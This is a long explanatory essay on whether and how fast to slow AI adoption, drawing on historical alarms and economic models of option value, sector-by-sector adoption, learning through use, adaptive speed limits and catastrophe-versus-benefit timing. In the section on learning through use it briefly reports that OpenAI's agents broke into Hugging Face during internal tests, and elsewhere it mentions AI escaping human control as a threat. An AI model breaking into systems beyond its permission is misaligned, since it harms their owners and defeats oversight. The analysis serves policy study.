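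An alarm combines a prediction that something will be lost with a judgement that the loss will outweigh the gain. People have often predicted the loss correctly but misjudged whether it would outweigh the gain. Higgins looks at the whole economy over 150 years, but a weaver in 1810 had perhaps 20 years of work left. If power looms had spread half as fast, more weavers could have finished their careers and fewer young people would have entered a dying trade, although everyone else would have paid more for cloth in the meantime. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* points out that the Luddites feared the social and economic effects of machines, not machines as such, and objected to who controlled the change. A share in the profits might have satisfied them as much as a delay would have.

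These examples cannot establish how often alarms are false, because the rate depends on whether one lists cases like coffee and novels or cases like asbestos and lead. Even Hansen and Tickner's larger collection left the rate very uncertain. The old alarms were also mostly about jobs, morals and habits, so their failure is some reason to doubt that AI will cause permanent mass unemployment, but it hardly bears on whether AI agents will escape human control.

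Warnings about AI itself already have a mixed record. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in September 2025, notes that AI had not manipulated elections on the scale many people feared, while the harm some users suffered from AI companions and flattering chatbots surprised most observers. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society should be ready to react quickly, because it will often prepare for the wrong harms.

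### Whether institutions already slow AI down

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, individuals deciding to use those products, and diffusion, in which use spreads more widely and organisations adapt. They argue that each has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in the laboratory does not bring a sudden change in society.

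Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electrification. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only when they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In a 2026 conversation with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the effects to take decades.

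If they are right, society already supplies much of the delay that others want governments to impose. Several surveys published in 2026 support the first part of this claim, that use is wide but shallow:

- The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American organisation, published a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. According to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), 69 percent of the firms used AI, but 89 percent reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.
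- In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 people who had taken its course for owners of small American businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that only 15 percent had fully integrated AI into their main operations. People who take such a course are probably keener on new tools than most owners.
- The US Chamber of Commerce found a lower figure for use by small businesses, 66 percent, but that was up from 23 percent in 2023, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026).

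Estimates of AI use depend heavily on the survey question. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) says that 40 percent of American employees reported using AI at work in 2025. That November, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* put the share at 11 percent, based on a government survey that asked firms whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks. The executives' answers about productivity are also dated, because they cover 2023 to 2025, when models were much less capable.

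Electrification may also be too slow a model for how technology spreads now. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo studied 31 technologies in 139 countries and found that the typical adoption lag fell from 50 years for technologies introduced before 1950 to 15 years for those introduced after 2000. Speed also varies by sector. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that coding assistants became widespread among programmers within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match human accuracy in research often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training.

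The AI Futures Project, which published the "AI 2027" scenario about rapid AI progress, made a more basic objection in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace of adoption. Doctors, for example, did not wait for hospitals to buy approved software. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. "Clinical decisions" can cover much more than diagnosis, so both figures may be accurate.

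The AI Futures Project's more important example is the AI companies. They are expert users, face little regulation and can use a new model in their own research immediately. Mint's November 2026 column *Data-centre slowdown* described the resulting gap. AI laboratories were using their systems to improve unreleased models, while the columnist's bank still had no chatbot that could sort out a funds transfer.

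Institutions' slow adoption of AI also does nothing to delay criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay from May 2026. They write that an attacker need not go through organisational adoption. Their case against strict controls rests instead on better defences, such as stronger computer security and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They also doubt that restrictions could keep dangerous capabilities scarce for more than a few months.

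Historical cases of slow adoption are good evidence about jobs and productivity, where a government that slowed adoption further might only delay the benefits. They are weak evidence about cyberattacks or what happens inside AI companies. Some of the slowness comes from regulation, such as the approval of medical devices. If a hospital adopts AI carefully because the law requires it, that is no reason to repeal the law.

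### Missing cases and missing outcomes

Like the European Environment Agency's case studies, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* selects cases by their outcome. It looks for occasions when someone gave up a valuable technology because of harm to others, so it cannot show how often restraint succeeds. Twenty successes could come from 25 attempts or from 2,000. A fairer study would start with every technology that experts called dangerous in, say, 1970, and follow all of them to the present.

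Even with a complete list of historical cases, nobody can observe what would have happened if the technologies had not been slowed. Grace mentions that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s. Strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide during that time. Multiplying those deaths by the length of the ban would overstate how many it caused. There was still no licensed vaccine nearly two decades after the ban ended, so it cannot have been the only obstacle, and many of those people would have died anyway.

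The historical record also cannot include a technology that caused human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. If the inhabitants of each of 1,000 planets invented three technologies, and each technology had an even chance of killing everyone on its planet, about 125 planets would still have inhabitants. Historians on those planets would find three dangerous inventions and no extinctions in their records, and might conclude that alarm about a fourth was overblown. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this effect the anthropic shadow. Philosophers disagree about how much it matters. Teruji Thomas has argued that it does not bias estimates of risk from the historical record, partly because survival is itself more likely if the risk is low.

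Near misses and disasters that kill thousands are more reliable evidence about risk than the absence of extinctions, because people survive such events and can record them. For AI, this evidence would have to come from incidents with AI systems.

### Systems that help build their successors

Earlier technologies have also helped to improve themselves. Engineers use computers to design better computers, and factories use machine tools to make machine tools. But people did most of the thinking, so their working speed limited the pace of improvement. If AI takes over much of the research, that limit weakens, and past lags become a poor guide to future ones.

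Frances Kelsey could hold up thalidomide for 14 months because the drug did not change during that time. A regulator who spent 14 months on one AI model might finish after its developer had replaced it twice. The developer could also have used the model inside the company throughout the review, which has no real equivalent for a sedative.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement will overturn their argument, because many obstacles to using AI lie outside the systems. For example, a better model still needs a hospital's permission and a patient's consent. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each system builds a more capable one. Their *At a glance* lists an August 2026 essay that argues, on early evidence from two case studies, that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. But agents can speed up research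 well before they can direct it, by writing code and running experiments that people have planned.

The essay *AI is not normal technology* objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's choice of reference class. It argues that gradual early effects would not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. This is a fair criticism of the inference, since a slow technology and an accelerating one can look alike in their first years. It does not show that AI will accelerate, which is a question about AI research rather than history.

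### The condition that history informs best

History is most useful for judging the fourth of the four conditions for a case for delay, particularly whether people can carry out a delay at all. The legislatures, regulators, companies and professions that would have to slow AI are the same kinds of institution that slowed drugs, reactors and gene splicing, so their past behaviour is direct evidence of how they enforce rules and when they let temporary measures drag on. There is less evidence on whether delay would give a rival an advantage. The closest case is nuclear weapons, and the leading powers did not stop developing them.

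Historical cases help somewhat with the second condition, since leaded petrol and recombinant DNA show what people can and cannot learn during a halt. They are less useful for the third. Economists can estimate deaths from coal smoke or a delayed medicine, but those estimates do not carry over to AI, whose benefits are different. On the first condition, precedents make it reasonable to expect lost jobs, misuse and harms that nobody predicted. They give no basis for estimating the probability that AI will escape human control, because no earlier technology was capable of acting to escape it.

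## Models of waiting to learn before an irreversible step

People who cannot say how likely an AI disaster is may still want to wait until they know more. Economists have studied this reasoning since the 1970s. They assume some probability of harm, then work out when better information is worth the delay.

### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions about developing wild land. People who flood a valley for a dam cannot get it back, but if they leave it alone they can still flood it next year. If they might learn in the meantime how much the valley is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value, called option value, because it keeps the choice open until they know more. This value doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so it matters even to someone who cares only about the average result.

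The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a country could hand its welfare offices over to an AI system, but would then lose the staff who know how to run them. Using invented figures, the system brings gains worth 10 a year. There is a 20 percent chance that it also does damage worth 40 a year, in which case the net loss is 30 a year. The country looks two years ahead and cannot reverse the handover during that time.

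- If it adopts the system now, it can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 a year, or 4 in total.
- If it spends a year finding out whether the system is harmful, and adopts it only if it is not, it gains nothing in the first year and can expect 0.8 × 10 = 8 in the second.

Adopting now is better than never adopting, but waiting has twice the expected net benefit of adopting now. A government that checked only whether expected benefits exceeded expected harm would adopt immediately and miss the larger benefit of waiting.

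*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) describes two ways economists measure this advantage. Arrow and Fisher measure the value of the new information to someone who waits, which is 6 here because waiting without learning would be worth only 2. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, in their work on business investment, measure how much being able to postpone improves on adopting now, which is 4 here.

Waiting is better only because the country learns something. If a year's study had a chance *s* of exposing a harmful system, waiting would be worth 2 + 6*s*, which beats adopting now only if *s* is above one in three. Over ten years, though, a 4 percent chance would be enough, because the country would give up one year's expected gain of 2 for a chance of avoiding nine years of damage. A short delay can therefore be worthwhile even if the study will probably find nothing, provided the step is irreversible.

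If the country could drop the system after a year, it should adopt it at once. It would expect to gain 2 in the first year, learn by using the system whether it was harmful, and expect to gain 8 in the second.

### Which sectors should switch, and when

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, extended this idea from one decision to a whole economy. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine a planner who decides when each of many sectors should replace an old technology with a new one. Their model has four main parts:

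- **Growth.** The two technologies may start out equally good, but the new one improves faster.
- **Disaster.** The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, the disaster arrives at a random date, with the same chance each year.
- **Belief.** Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming. Each quiet year makes it less likely, so no news is good news.
- **Irreversibility.** When the disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched can't go back, and they suffer damage for ever. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is schools that cannot give up chatbots even after it becomes clear that pupils are learning less.

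Damage in a sector is a multiple of what that sector produces with the new technology, so a more capable technology does more harm. The multiple differs between sectors, and the planner knows each one.

A sector should switch when its extra output this year is greater than the chance of getting trapped multiplied by what that would cost. Safer sectors therefore go first. At any time there is a threshold *L*, and a sector should switch if its damage multiple is below it. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well,

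*L* = 1 + (*ρ* − *g*) × [(1 − *R*) / (*μλη*) − *R* / (*ρ* − *h*)].

*R* is the quality of the old technology divided by that of the new one, *g* is the growth rate of the new technology, and *h* is that of the old. The discount rate *ρ* measures how much less people value output that comes a year later. *μ* is the believed probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the yearly chance that it arrives if it is coming, and *η* is the chance that a sector cannot switch back once it arrives. The product *μλη* is the chance of getting trapped this year. As this chance falls, and as the new technology improves relative to the old, the threshold rises and more sectors switch.

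Acemoglu and Lensman tried the formula with a 20 percent initial probability of disaster, an average wait of 20 years before it arrives, and half the sectors unable to switch back. They assumed that the old technology grows at 2 percent a year, that the discount rate is 4 percent, and that damage ranges evenly from one to five times a sector's output.

For example, after 30 quiet years in which the new technology grows at 2.6 percent, the belief in a disaster has fallen to 5.3 percent, so the yearly chance of getting trapped is 0.00132. The old technology is 0.835 times as good as the new one. The expression in square brackets is about 125 − 42 = 83, and *L* is 1 + 0.014 × 83, or 2.16. Sectors whose damage would be between 1 and 2.16 times their output, which make up 29 percent of the total, should have switched.

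The formula gives these results for the four decades:

| Year | Belief that a disaster is coming | Sectors that should have switched, 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have switched, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |

At 2.6 percent growth, the first sectors should switch in about year 18 and the last in year 43, which Acemoglu and Lensman round to about 40 years. At 3.8 percent, adoption begins in about year 9 but falls behind the slower-growing case around year 22 and takes almost 60 years to finish.

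### Why faster growth can mean a longer wait

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a country adopts a technology later if it improves faster, except in the early years, for two reasons. The damage in a sector that can't stop using the technology grows as the technology improves. Fast growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses only a small share of them.

The first effect is strong when growth is close to the discount rate. With a 4 percent discount rate and 2.6 percent growth, the present value of permanent damage is about 71 times the first year's damage (1 / (0.04 − 0.026)). At 3.8 percent growth, it is 500 times the first year's damage. The faster growth makes getting trapped about seven times worse, while the technology improves only a little faster. If growth came even closer to the discount rate, optimal adoption would fall towards zero.

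This result depends heavily on the assumption that a sector stays trapped for ever. If people could free it after 30 years, the two multiples would be about 24 and 29, and growth would make little difference to the loss from getting trapped. A society with rapidly improving technology would probably find a way to repair its schools eventually. Permanence is more plausible for disasters that destroy the ability to make repairs, such as a lasting loss of human control.

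The result also depends on damage growing with capability. When Acemoglu and Lensman held damage fixed instead, they found that adoption should be much quicker and that faster growth speeds adoption up. They think many of AI's suspected dangers would grow with capability. That is reasonable for cyberattacks or disinformation, where a better tool does more harm, but less so for harm from AI's mistakes, which better systems should make less often.

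The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman took the growth rates from a 2023 report by the consulting firm McKinsey. They doubled the 10 percent median risk of extinction or similar catastrophe in a survey of AI experts to include lesser disasters, and they chose the range of damage and the share of trapped sectors themselves. They also assumed that the two technologies start out equally good, which leaves little reason to switch for years. If the new technology were 50 percent better from the start, the formula at 2.6 percent growth would have 12 percent of sectors switch immediately and the rest within about 29 years. Adoption would still be gradual, but it would be complete 14 years earlier.

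In the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) kept the calibration and the two adoption times. They made several changes to the argument around them:

- The summary now says that faster growth slows the best rate of adoption if damage is large, a condition that the earlier summary left out.
- A new result in the main text covers sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. Faster growth should speed up adoption there, though it should still be gradual.
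- They corrected the condition under which adoption accelerates. The working paper required the new technology's growth advantage to be large enough, but its own proof implied that the advantage must be small enough. The limit rises over time, so adoption eventually accelerates in any case.
- They added that when the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance that it is large lengthens the best delay, even if the expected damage is small.
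- They warned readers to interpret the conclusions "with caution" because these depend on the assumptions.

Acemoglu and Lensman measure a disaster in lost output, whereas the models of the economist Charles Jones and the philosopher Nick Bostrom weigh human extinction against the benefits of getting advanced AI sooner. The planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model also controls the entire economy and has no foreign rival, so someone who shares Treasury Secretary Bessent's fear of China could accept the mathematics and still reject a delay.

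### Firms that bear only part of the damage

When firms choose for themselves, they weigh the extra output against only the damage they would bear, so they switch too early. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by supposing that a firm bears the square root of the total damage multiple. If society suffers damage worth four times the firm's output, the firm bears damage worth twice its output.

With 2.6 percent growth, a sector whose damage would be three times its output should wait until about year 35 to switch, but its firm switches in about year 27. By year 30, firms in 92 percent of sectors have switched, when only 29 percent should have. With 3.8 percent growth, firms in 37 percent of sectors have switched by year 30, when only 14 percent should have.

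Even these firms wait much longer than real ones. At 2.6 percent growth, none of them would use the new technology for 18 years, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that every trapped firm would suffer private damage at least equal to its output. Real firms evidently expect to lose much less, since most of the 6,000 firms in the recent international survey already use AI. The gap between what firms do and what would be best may therefore be larger than in the calibration, unless the real damage is also smaller.

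A tax on using the technology could correct the firms' choices. It would equal the expected damage a firm imposes on others, so each sector would need its own rate. If the damage in a sector were four times its output, firms bore half of it, and growth were 2.6 percent, the tax would start at 71 percent of output and fall to 19 percent by year 30 as a disaster came to seem less likely.

A single rate for all sectors is simpler, but it cannot change the order in which they switch. Firms with the least to lose would still go first, and they may do the most harm to others. Acemoglu and Lensman mention social media companies, which could profit from AI-made disinformation even while it damaged democracy.

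To deal with this, they propose a regulatory sandbox, in which the government allows the new technology immediately in sectors where the possible damage is below some limit and bans it in the others until a set date. They prove that when firms bear only part of the damage, some combination of limit and date always improves on leaving firms unregulated.

In the example with 2.6 percent growth, the government could ban the more dangerous half of the sectors from switching until year 35. Their firms would otherwise have started between years 27 and 31. The most dangerous sector would still switch about eight years too early, but no sector would do worse than without the ban. The government would need to know only which half each sector belonged to, not the exact damage.

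The published version compares this with the European Union's AI Act, which puts stricter rules on uses it classes as high-risk, such as running critical infrastructure. The comparison supports sorting uses by danger more than slowing AI in general. It also assumes that governments can keep a technology out of one sector while people use it in another. That is feasible for a diagnostic tool that a hospital must buy and install, but much harder for a general chatbot that a doctor can open on a phone.

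### Harms that people discover only through use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can often recognise misuse before a technology spreads widely. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, calls this "lab learning" and thinks their conclusion depends on it. His paper *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) examines what changes if people discover harm only by using AI.

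His model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses what share *x* of the economy uses AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out by the end of that period is also *x*. Nobody learns anything if nobody uses it, and universal use reveals the truth for certain. If no harm appears, the planner's belief in it falls from *μ* to

*μ*(1 − *x*) / [*μ*(1 − *x*) + 1 − *μ*].

The benefits-office example fits this model, with a benefit of 10, possible damage of 40 and a 20 percent chance of harm. If the periods count equally and lab learning is perfect, the best choices are as follows:

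| How the country learns | Can it switch back? | Best use in the first year | Expected gain over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| By waiting | No | None | 8 |
| By waiting | Yes | Everywhere | 10 |
| Only through use | No | Two-thirds of offices | 4.7 |
| Only through use | Yes | Everywhere | 10 |

If the country learns only through use, it learns nothing from a year of waiting, and complete delay is worth just 2. Use in two-thirds of the offices gives a good chance of discovering the harm while keeping the other third out of danger.

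Learning through use can even justify adopting a technology that looks bad. With a 30 percent chance of harm, the country would expect to lose 2 in the first year. If it can switch back, it should adopt the system everywhere anyway, because what it learns brings an expected gain of 7 in the second. In general, if *b* is the benefit, *d* the damage and *β* the weight on the second period, full adoption of a reversible technology is worthwhile up to a probability of harm of

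(1 + *β*)*b* / (*d* + *βb*).

This condition follows from Gans's calculation of the expected gain, although the paper prints the condition with a minus sign in the denominator, apparently by mistake. The limit is 40 percent in the example and would drop to 2 percent if the possible damage were 1,000 instead of 40. The argument for learning quickly is therefore weaker when the stakes are higher, and it fails if the first sign of harm is an irreversible catastrophe.

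When adoption is irreversible, the possibility of learning makes an optimistic planner slower and can make a pessimistic one faster. A planner who would otherwise have adopted AI everywhere holds some of it back in case harm appears, while one who would never have adopted it may start with a limited trial. In the example, a country that thought harm was 28 percent likely should start by adopting AI in about 43 percent of its offices.

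Gans assumes that the chance of discovery rises only in proportion to use, which makes small trials look worse than they often are. If the country could try the system in 5 percent of its offices and had an 80 percent chance of detecting any harm there, the trial would be worth 6.7, compared with 4.7 for putting the system in two-thirds of the offices. A small trial can detect wrong benefit payments, for instance, because each office makes thousands of payments. It is much less likely to detect harm that appears only when everyone uses the system, such as the loss of trained staff across the country.

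Which kind of learning applies to AI depends on the danger. Gans thinks laboratory tests work best for products such as drugs, where the process is the same inside and outside the laboratory, and less well where people change their behaviour in response to AI. Chatbots in schools, for example, might discourage pupils at first but later give them new ways to learn, and no short test would show both effects. By contrast, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, so the company could learn about that danger without releasing anything, though it did so by running the agents rather than by waiting.

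Gans's argument is therefore a good objection to a long delay in releasing AI for ordinary uses with reversible effects. It is a weaker objection to delaying release while a company investigates a danger already found in its tests. It also gives little reason to hurry if nobody independent is looking for the harm, as was the case with leaded petrol.

Gans points out that spending to reduce harm, such as on computer security or retraining for workers, makes learning through use less harmful but also makes the knowledge less valuable, because there is less damage left to avoid. In his model, a government that prepares well for a reversible harm has less reason to hurry adoption in order to discover it.

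*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) extends the argument to two competing versions of a technology, either of which may prove harmful. If the government bans one in advance, people learn nothing about it. Making firms liable for any harm they cause lets them go ahead but forces them to take the risk into account, and Gans finds that this works better than a ban in many cases.

He opens with Thomas Midgley's two inventions, leaded petrol and CFCs, which also show where liability is weak. For decades nobody could have proved in court how much a particular company's petrol had harmed a particular child. Liability works better when harm appears quickly, someone can trace it, and the company can afford to pay. It gives a firm little reason to avoid a disaster whose damages would be many times what the firm could pay.

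### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

People usually learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, which can mean deploying it more widely or developing it further, and it can never scale back down. The firm learns as the scale increases and as time passes. Some dangers become apparent only with both scale and time, such as a side effect that appears only after many people have used a product for years.

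A regulator wants to steer the firm but does not know how much the firm has learned or exactly how it weighs gains against losses. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, which is a maximum scale for each period that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the limit at the scale it would choose if it made the decision alone, using only what it knows. The firm may stay below that limit.

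They prove two theorems about this rule:

1. No other system of caps, taxes and payments gives society a better guaranteed result. "Guaranteed" means the result in the worst case, whatever the firm privately learns and however strongly it favours risk.
2. If the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the speed limit is the only rule with that guarantee which the regulator will never have a good reason to replace later.

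The reasoning behind the first theorem is fairly simple, although the proof is long. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, no rule can do better than the path the regulator would have chosen. If the firm knows more and decides to go more slowly, it must have seen a reason for caution, and that reason is also sufficient for society because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is.

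In the benefits-office example with learning only through use, the regulator would limit the system to two-thirds of the offices in the first year. A supplier that received all the benefit and bore half of the damage would want the system in every office, so it would install as many as the limit allowed. But if its own tests had shown that the system was harmful, it would expect to lose 10 a year and would not install it anywhere. The country would then avoid the damage even if the regulator never saw the tests.

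The second theorem concerns whether anyone will believe that the regulator will keep to the rule. A firm that expects the regulator to give in may change its behaviour now to influence the next rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that this limit gives the regulator no incentive to give in, but they assume a regulator who cares only about the public good. A real regulator can also fail to update an outdated rule, as the NIH did with its recombinant DNA guidelines, and the theorem does not rule that out because it covers only incentives.

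Both theorems rest on strong assumptions. The technology is either good, so that more of it always benefits society, or bad, so that more of it always does harm. The firm and the regulator start with the same probability that it is good, and the firm learns at least as much as the regulator. The regulator can see the scale and enforce the limit completely.

The firm must also gain when society gains and lose when society loses, while caring relatively less about the losses. A social media company that profits from harmful disinformation doesn't meet this condition. It would probably go as fast as the limit allowed, so society would get the regulator's planned path but no benefit from what the company knew. A firm that is more cautious than society, perhaps because it fears lawsuits, is a more serious problem, because it might hold back a useful product and a speed limit can't make it go faster.

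Koh and Sanguanmoo also model only one firm, with no competitors. When several companies race, one may ignore a worrying test result because it expects the others to continue. Going slower would then no longer be a free choice that reveals what the company knows. A limit on all the companies might help, but the model does not include one.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorems give the form a rule should take, but not how fast AI should advance. To calculate the limit, the regulator still needs a probability of harm and an estimate of the damage. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the limit, who should decide and how anyone would monitor compliance. They say the 2023 call for a six-month pause seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from building them. The point about learning is fair, but the absence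 of significant harm does not show that the risk was worth taking.

So far, waiting has helped only because it brings information. Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider a version in which people can use the time to make a dangerous technology safe, for example through research or new laws, and in which this gets harder as the scale grows. An adaptive speed limit still has both properties if the regulator accounts for the chance of a repair. This version is closer to Amodei's reasoning for his proposed waiting period, since he wants developers to use the time for alignment work. A year without incidents would then be weak grounds for raising the limit if safety research had made no progress.

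## Models that weigh catastrophe against the benefits of arriving sooner

If advanced AI could cure most diseases, some people would die while waiting for it to become safer. Jones and Bostrom weigh these deaths against the chance that AI kills everyone.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma*, 2024), Jones asked how long a society should use an AI that makes people richer but might wipe them out. In the simplest version, each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent, about five times the usual American growth rate, and carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction. Jones made up the risk figures to show how they change the answer.

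To compare money with lives, Jones uses estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times an average person's yearly consumption. A 1 percent chance of extinction is then as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption. Since a year of AI adds 10 percent, people should use it. They should continue as long as

*δ* × *v* < *g*,

where *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction, *v* is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, and *g* is the growth rate. As people get richer, *v* rises because an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when it reaches 10. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, the loss would be 12 percent from the start, and they should never use the AI at all.

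How soon *v* reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with *γ*. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if it is 3, a quarter as much. The table shows Jones's results for a yearly risk of 1 percent. The last two columns come from a second version of the model, in which society takes the whole risk at once when it adopts the AI.

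| *γ* | Best length of use | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk | Highest acceptable one-off risk | The same, if AI also doubles life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% | 5% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% | 2% | 27% |

With *γ* at 2 or more, Jones finds that people should accept at most a 7 percent risk of extinction in exchange for unlimited wealth. Infinite consumption would make a person only a sixth better off than an average American today, and ordinary growth would eventually provide part of that gain anyway. With *γ* at 1, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that result unappealing, and much of the economic literature assumes a *γ* above 1. The model also implies that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich people, because extra consumption would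 benefit them more.

Longer lives raise the risk people could accept because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones supposes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. He also discounts the future by 1 percent a year. A future with the higher death rate is worth 1 / 0.02 = 50 years of present life, and one with the lower rate is worth 1 / 0.015 = 67. People could accept a 25 percent chance of losing everything in return for that improvement alone, and faster growth raises that figure by a few percentage points.

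This model assumes that waiting does not make AI safer. Jones acknowledges that delaying AI until research has lowered the risk may be best, and examines safety spending separately in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (2025). Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended the model to include pauses. According to an August 2025 correction, a coding error had affected the results on pausing, and some pauses were worthwhile once the code was fixed.

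### Launching now or never

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only people alive today and mostly measures success by their life expectancy. He rejects the comparison of superintelligence with Russian roulette and prefers to compare it with risky surgery for a fatal disease, because people are also dying without it, about 170,000 every day.

He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching is better when

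(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. The result depends on very long lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure is a poor guide to policy because nobody has to choose between deploying AI now and never deploying it. Bostrom told a reader that the figure shows only the conditions under which life expectancy rises, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading.

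### Waiting for the risk to fall

Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk over time. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5 percent) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400, or 0.07 percent). If the risk falls exponentially at rate *k*, the formula in the paper's appendix implies that people should launch once it reaches

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*).

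If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, *k* is 0.105 and the launch should happen when the risk has fallen to 18.6 percent. Another year of research would then remove about 2 percentage points of risk, but about 2 percent of people would die before a launch that would have succeeded, so waiting no longer helps.

A risk that starts at 50 percent takes 9.4 years to fall that far, which matches the wait listed in the paper. About 21 percent of people would die in the meantime. Someone alive today would have a 64 percent chance of living to see a successful launch, compared with 50 percent with an immediate launch.

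The optimal wait is shorter when safety research is very fast or very slow than when it moves at a moderate pace. If the risk fell by 90 percent a year, the optimal wait would be less than two years, because most of the work would be finished by then. If it fell by only 1 percent a year, it would be best to launch immediately, because too many people would die during the wait for a small gain in safety.

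The assumed death rate probably makes these waits too short. Bostrom chose 2.5 percent a year because it gives an average of 40 remaining years, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. Most people now alive will die several decades from now, so fewer of them would die during a short delay than the model implies. Their actual death rate would rise as they aged. With a death rate of 1 percent a year, the formula gives an optimal launch at a risk of about 8 percent, after 17 years instead of nine.

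Differences in death rate can also lead people who agree about the risk to disagree about timing. Someone with a 10 percent chance of dying each year should want to launch when the risk is 48 percent, which means waiting about four months in the same example. Someone with a 0.5 percent chance should prefer to wait about 24 years. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst off, who are often old or ill, favours an earlier launch. By the same reasoning, a treatment for ageing developed without superintelligence would allow a longer wait.

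### Discounting and risk aversion

Adding a discount rate greatly reduces the value of a very long life. At 3 percent a year, an expected 1,400 years is worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and an expected 40 years is worth about 18. In the choice between now and never, the highest risk worth taking then falls from 97 percent to 44 percent.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists the best waits under many combinations of assumptions, including these:

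| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch now |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years |
| 5% discount rate | 3.8 years | 12.5 years | 56 years |
| 3% rate, later life twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | Launch now |
| The same, with risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |
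| 3% rate, later life ten times as good | Launch now | 4.1 years | Launch now |

The last column is the most sensitive to the discount rate. When safety research is slow, a modest change in the rate can shift the result from an immediate launch to a wait of several decades.

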